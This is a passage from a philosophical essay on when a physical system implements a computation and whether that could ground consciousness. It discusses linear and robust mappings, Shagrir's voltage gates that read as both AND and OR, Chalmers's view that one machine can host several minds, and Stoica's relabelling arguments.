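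Most researchers allow only *linear* mappings, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. This excludes the contrived mappings, but also some networks that seem to be genuine implementations. For example, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store them in a way that no linear mapping captures. Sutter and colleagues conclude that if we give up linearity, we have no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

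In practice, the contrived mappings are very hard to find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that even powerful learning methods failed to find mappings that the researchers had already proved exist. But the encrypted simulation shows why how hard a mapping is to find is a poor test of whether a computation is there.

The same article describes a small device that tests our intuitions about translation. One part compares the first pair of objects. Another part works out the final answer from all four objects, without using the first comparison. No part compares the second pair, though we can infer the result of that comparison from the states of the two parts. If we allow any translation, the device implements the algorithm with two comparisons. The article accepts this conclusion, and suggests that it seems wrong because the algorithm would poorly explain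 what the device does. Someone who relied on the algorithm might make bad predictions about how the device would handle new kinds of objects.

This is a good reason for a scientist to prefer some mappings to others, and the right choice may vary with what she wants to predict. But it doesn't give us a criterion of consciousness, because whether a system has experiences should not depend on what anyone wants to explain.

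### Robust mappings

Another way to restrict mappings is to require that the match survive disturbances. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) defines implementation with an equation:

Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x))

Here x is a physical state, F gives the physical state that follows it, Π is the mapping, and G is the rule of the computation. The equation holds if running the system for a step and then applying the mapping gives the same result as applying the mapping first and then following the rule. The paper also requires robustness, which means that each formal state must correspond to a distinguishable region of physical states, and the system must move from one region to the correct next one despite noise.

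Requiring robustness excludes Putnam's rock, because its transitions are unreliable, but does not exclude the stored state and counter. If x consists of the stored state s and the count n, the equation holds because both sides equal Gⁿ⁺¹(s). An engineer can also make a digital counter as resistant to noise as any other part of a computer.

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini defend a "robust mapping account" in their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*. Roughly, they require the physical states to carry the same information about one another as the computational states do, so that the mapping does not supply information that the physical system lacks. This requirement is similar to Mallah's proposal and is better motivated than a fixed limit on complexity. But it would have to apply to each component separately to exclude the counter. The counter as a whole has the necessary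 information, since the stored state and the count together determine every later state of the computation.

### One machine, several minds

A limit could exclude all the trivial systems and still leave some machines with more than one legitimate mapping. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes an electronic gate for which this is possible. The gate has two inputs and one output, and its behaviour depends on three ranges of voltage. We can count as 1 either everything above 5 volts or everything above 2.5 volts.

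| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading with 5 volts as the boundary | Reading with 2.5 volts as the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 5 | 5 to 10 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| One above 5, one below 2.5 | 2.5 to 5 | 1 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| Both between 2.5 and 5 | 2.5 to 5 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| Both below 2.5 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

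With the boundary at 5 volts, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so this is an AND gate. With the boundary at 2.5 volts, one input of 1 is enough, so it is an OR gate. Shagrir also describes a gate that is an AND gate on both readings. An engineer could combine such gates into one machine that implements two different automata of the same size. If the gates have the same function on both readings, the machine could implement the same automaton twice, in different states. Shagrir suggests that this machine might have one experience of a wholly red ball and another of a wholly blue one.

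These mappings are not contrived, since they use the same voltages throughout, satisfy Chalmers's conditions and require no enormous machine. Applied strictly, Mallah's rule about the past would exclude both mappings, because we can infer from an output below 2.5 volts that both inputs were low, and from an output above 5 volts that both were high. But he allows differences within a range to be ignored, which permits both mappings again. A limit on complexity would not favour either one.

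Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can have several minds. A powerful computer might run two AI programs at once, and we would expect two minds if each program were sufficient for one. He therefore suggests that mental properties belong to a pair, consisting of a physical system and an automaton it implements, rather than to the system alone. The red and blue experiences would belong to different pairs, so nothing would look both red and blue to the same subject.

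Shagrir agrees that this is consistent but finds it troubling. If the machine's limbs responded only to voltages above 5, the mind on the other reading might believe it was controlling them when it was not. This makes Chalmers's view stranger but does not refute it. Few machines would have a second mind of this kind unless someone built them from special gates. A criterion could still classify such a machine as conscious, but without the pairs we could not tell how many subjects it contained or what each was experiencing.

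Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, argues that the problem affects ordinary computers too. Suppose a program keeps its input in memory, and the computer has a clock that never repeats a reading. Runs with different inputs then never pass through the same state. At each clock reading, we can swap the labels of two runs' states. The relabelled states still follow the program's rule, so a run on one input also counts as a run on the other. With n bits of input, a single run could count as any of 2ⁿ runs.

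Stoica illustrates this with a program for dividing 60 cents between two friends, in the form of three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin. The program checks only the division in which one friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. Moving the 25-cent coin and a 5-cent coin to the other friend would reduce the difference by twice 30 cents, so we can read the output as the result for that division by subtracting 60. This gives 0, which means that the division is fair. Stoica takes this to show that the computer had already checked the fair division in an encrypted form.

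The subtraction suggests a simpler explanation, that we ourselves check whether the division is fair when we decode the result. Stoica concedes that we would need a separate transformation for each division, so reading off all the answers would take time proportional to 2ⁿ. Chalmers's rule about separate regions also excludes the alternative readings, because in them the new difference depends on both the memory that holds the old difference and the memory that records who has which coin.

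Stoica replies that a requirement about parts does not belong in computer science. Universal computers can simulate machines whose states have a completely different structure, and he argues that they could not exist if a machine had to share the structure of what it computed. He allows that someone could develop a theory of "structure-dependent" computation, but does not think it would be a theory of computation in the standard sense. This is a fair point about what computer scientists usually mean by computation, but Chalmers needs a stricter relation, in which the parts of a machine affect one another as the parts of a brain do. A universal computer can satisfy that relation for some programs and not for others.

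Not every change of labels produces a new mind. Stoica describes a gate with a knob, a switch and a pointer, and lists eight ways to label their positions as true or false. The gate computes AND under some labellings and OR under others. A functional organization doesn't depend on what we call the states. Under all eight labellings, exactly one combination of knob and switch moves the pointer to a particular side, so the pattern of dependence is the same. Shagrir's gates differ because moving the boundary changes which voltages we group together, not only what we call the groups.

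Stoica also uses the multiplication of minds as evidence that human minds are not computations. He argues that if every relabelling of a brain produced a mind, most of those minds would hold wildly inconsistent beliefs, and anyone with reasonably consistent beliefs would be extraordinarily lucky. Stoica assumes that all the relabellings count and that we should regard ourselves as equally likely to be any of the resulting minds. Chalmers's idea of pairs does not answer the argument, since each incoherent mind would belong to a different pair. Chalmers has to deny that most of the relabellings are implementations, so he needs a limit on the mapping even if no rock counts as implementing a brain's computation.
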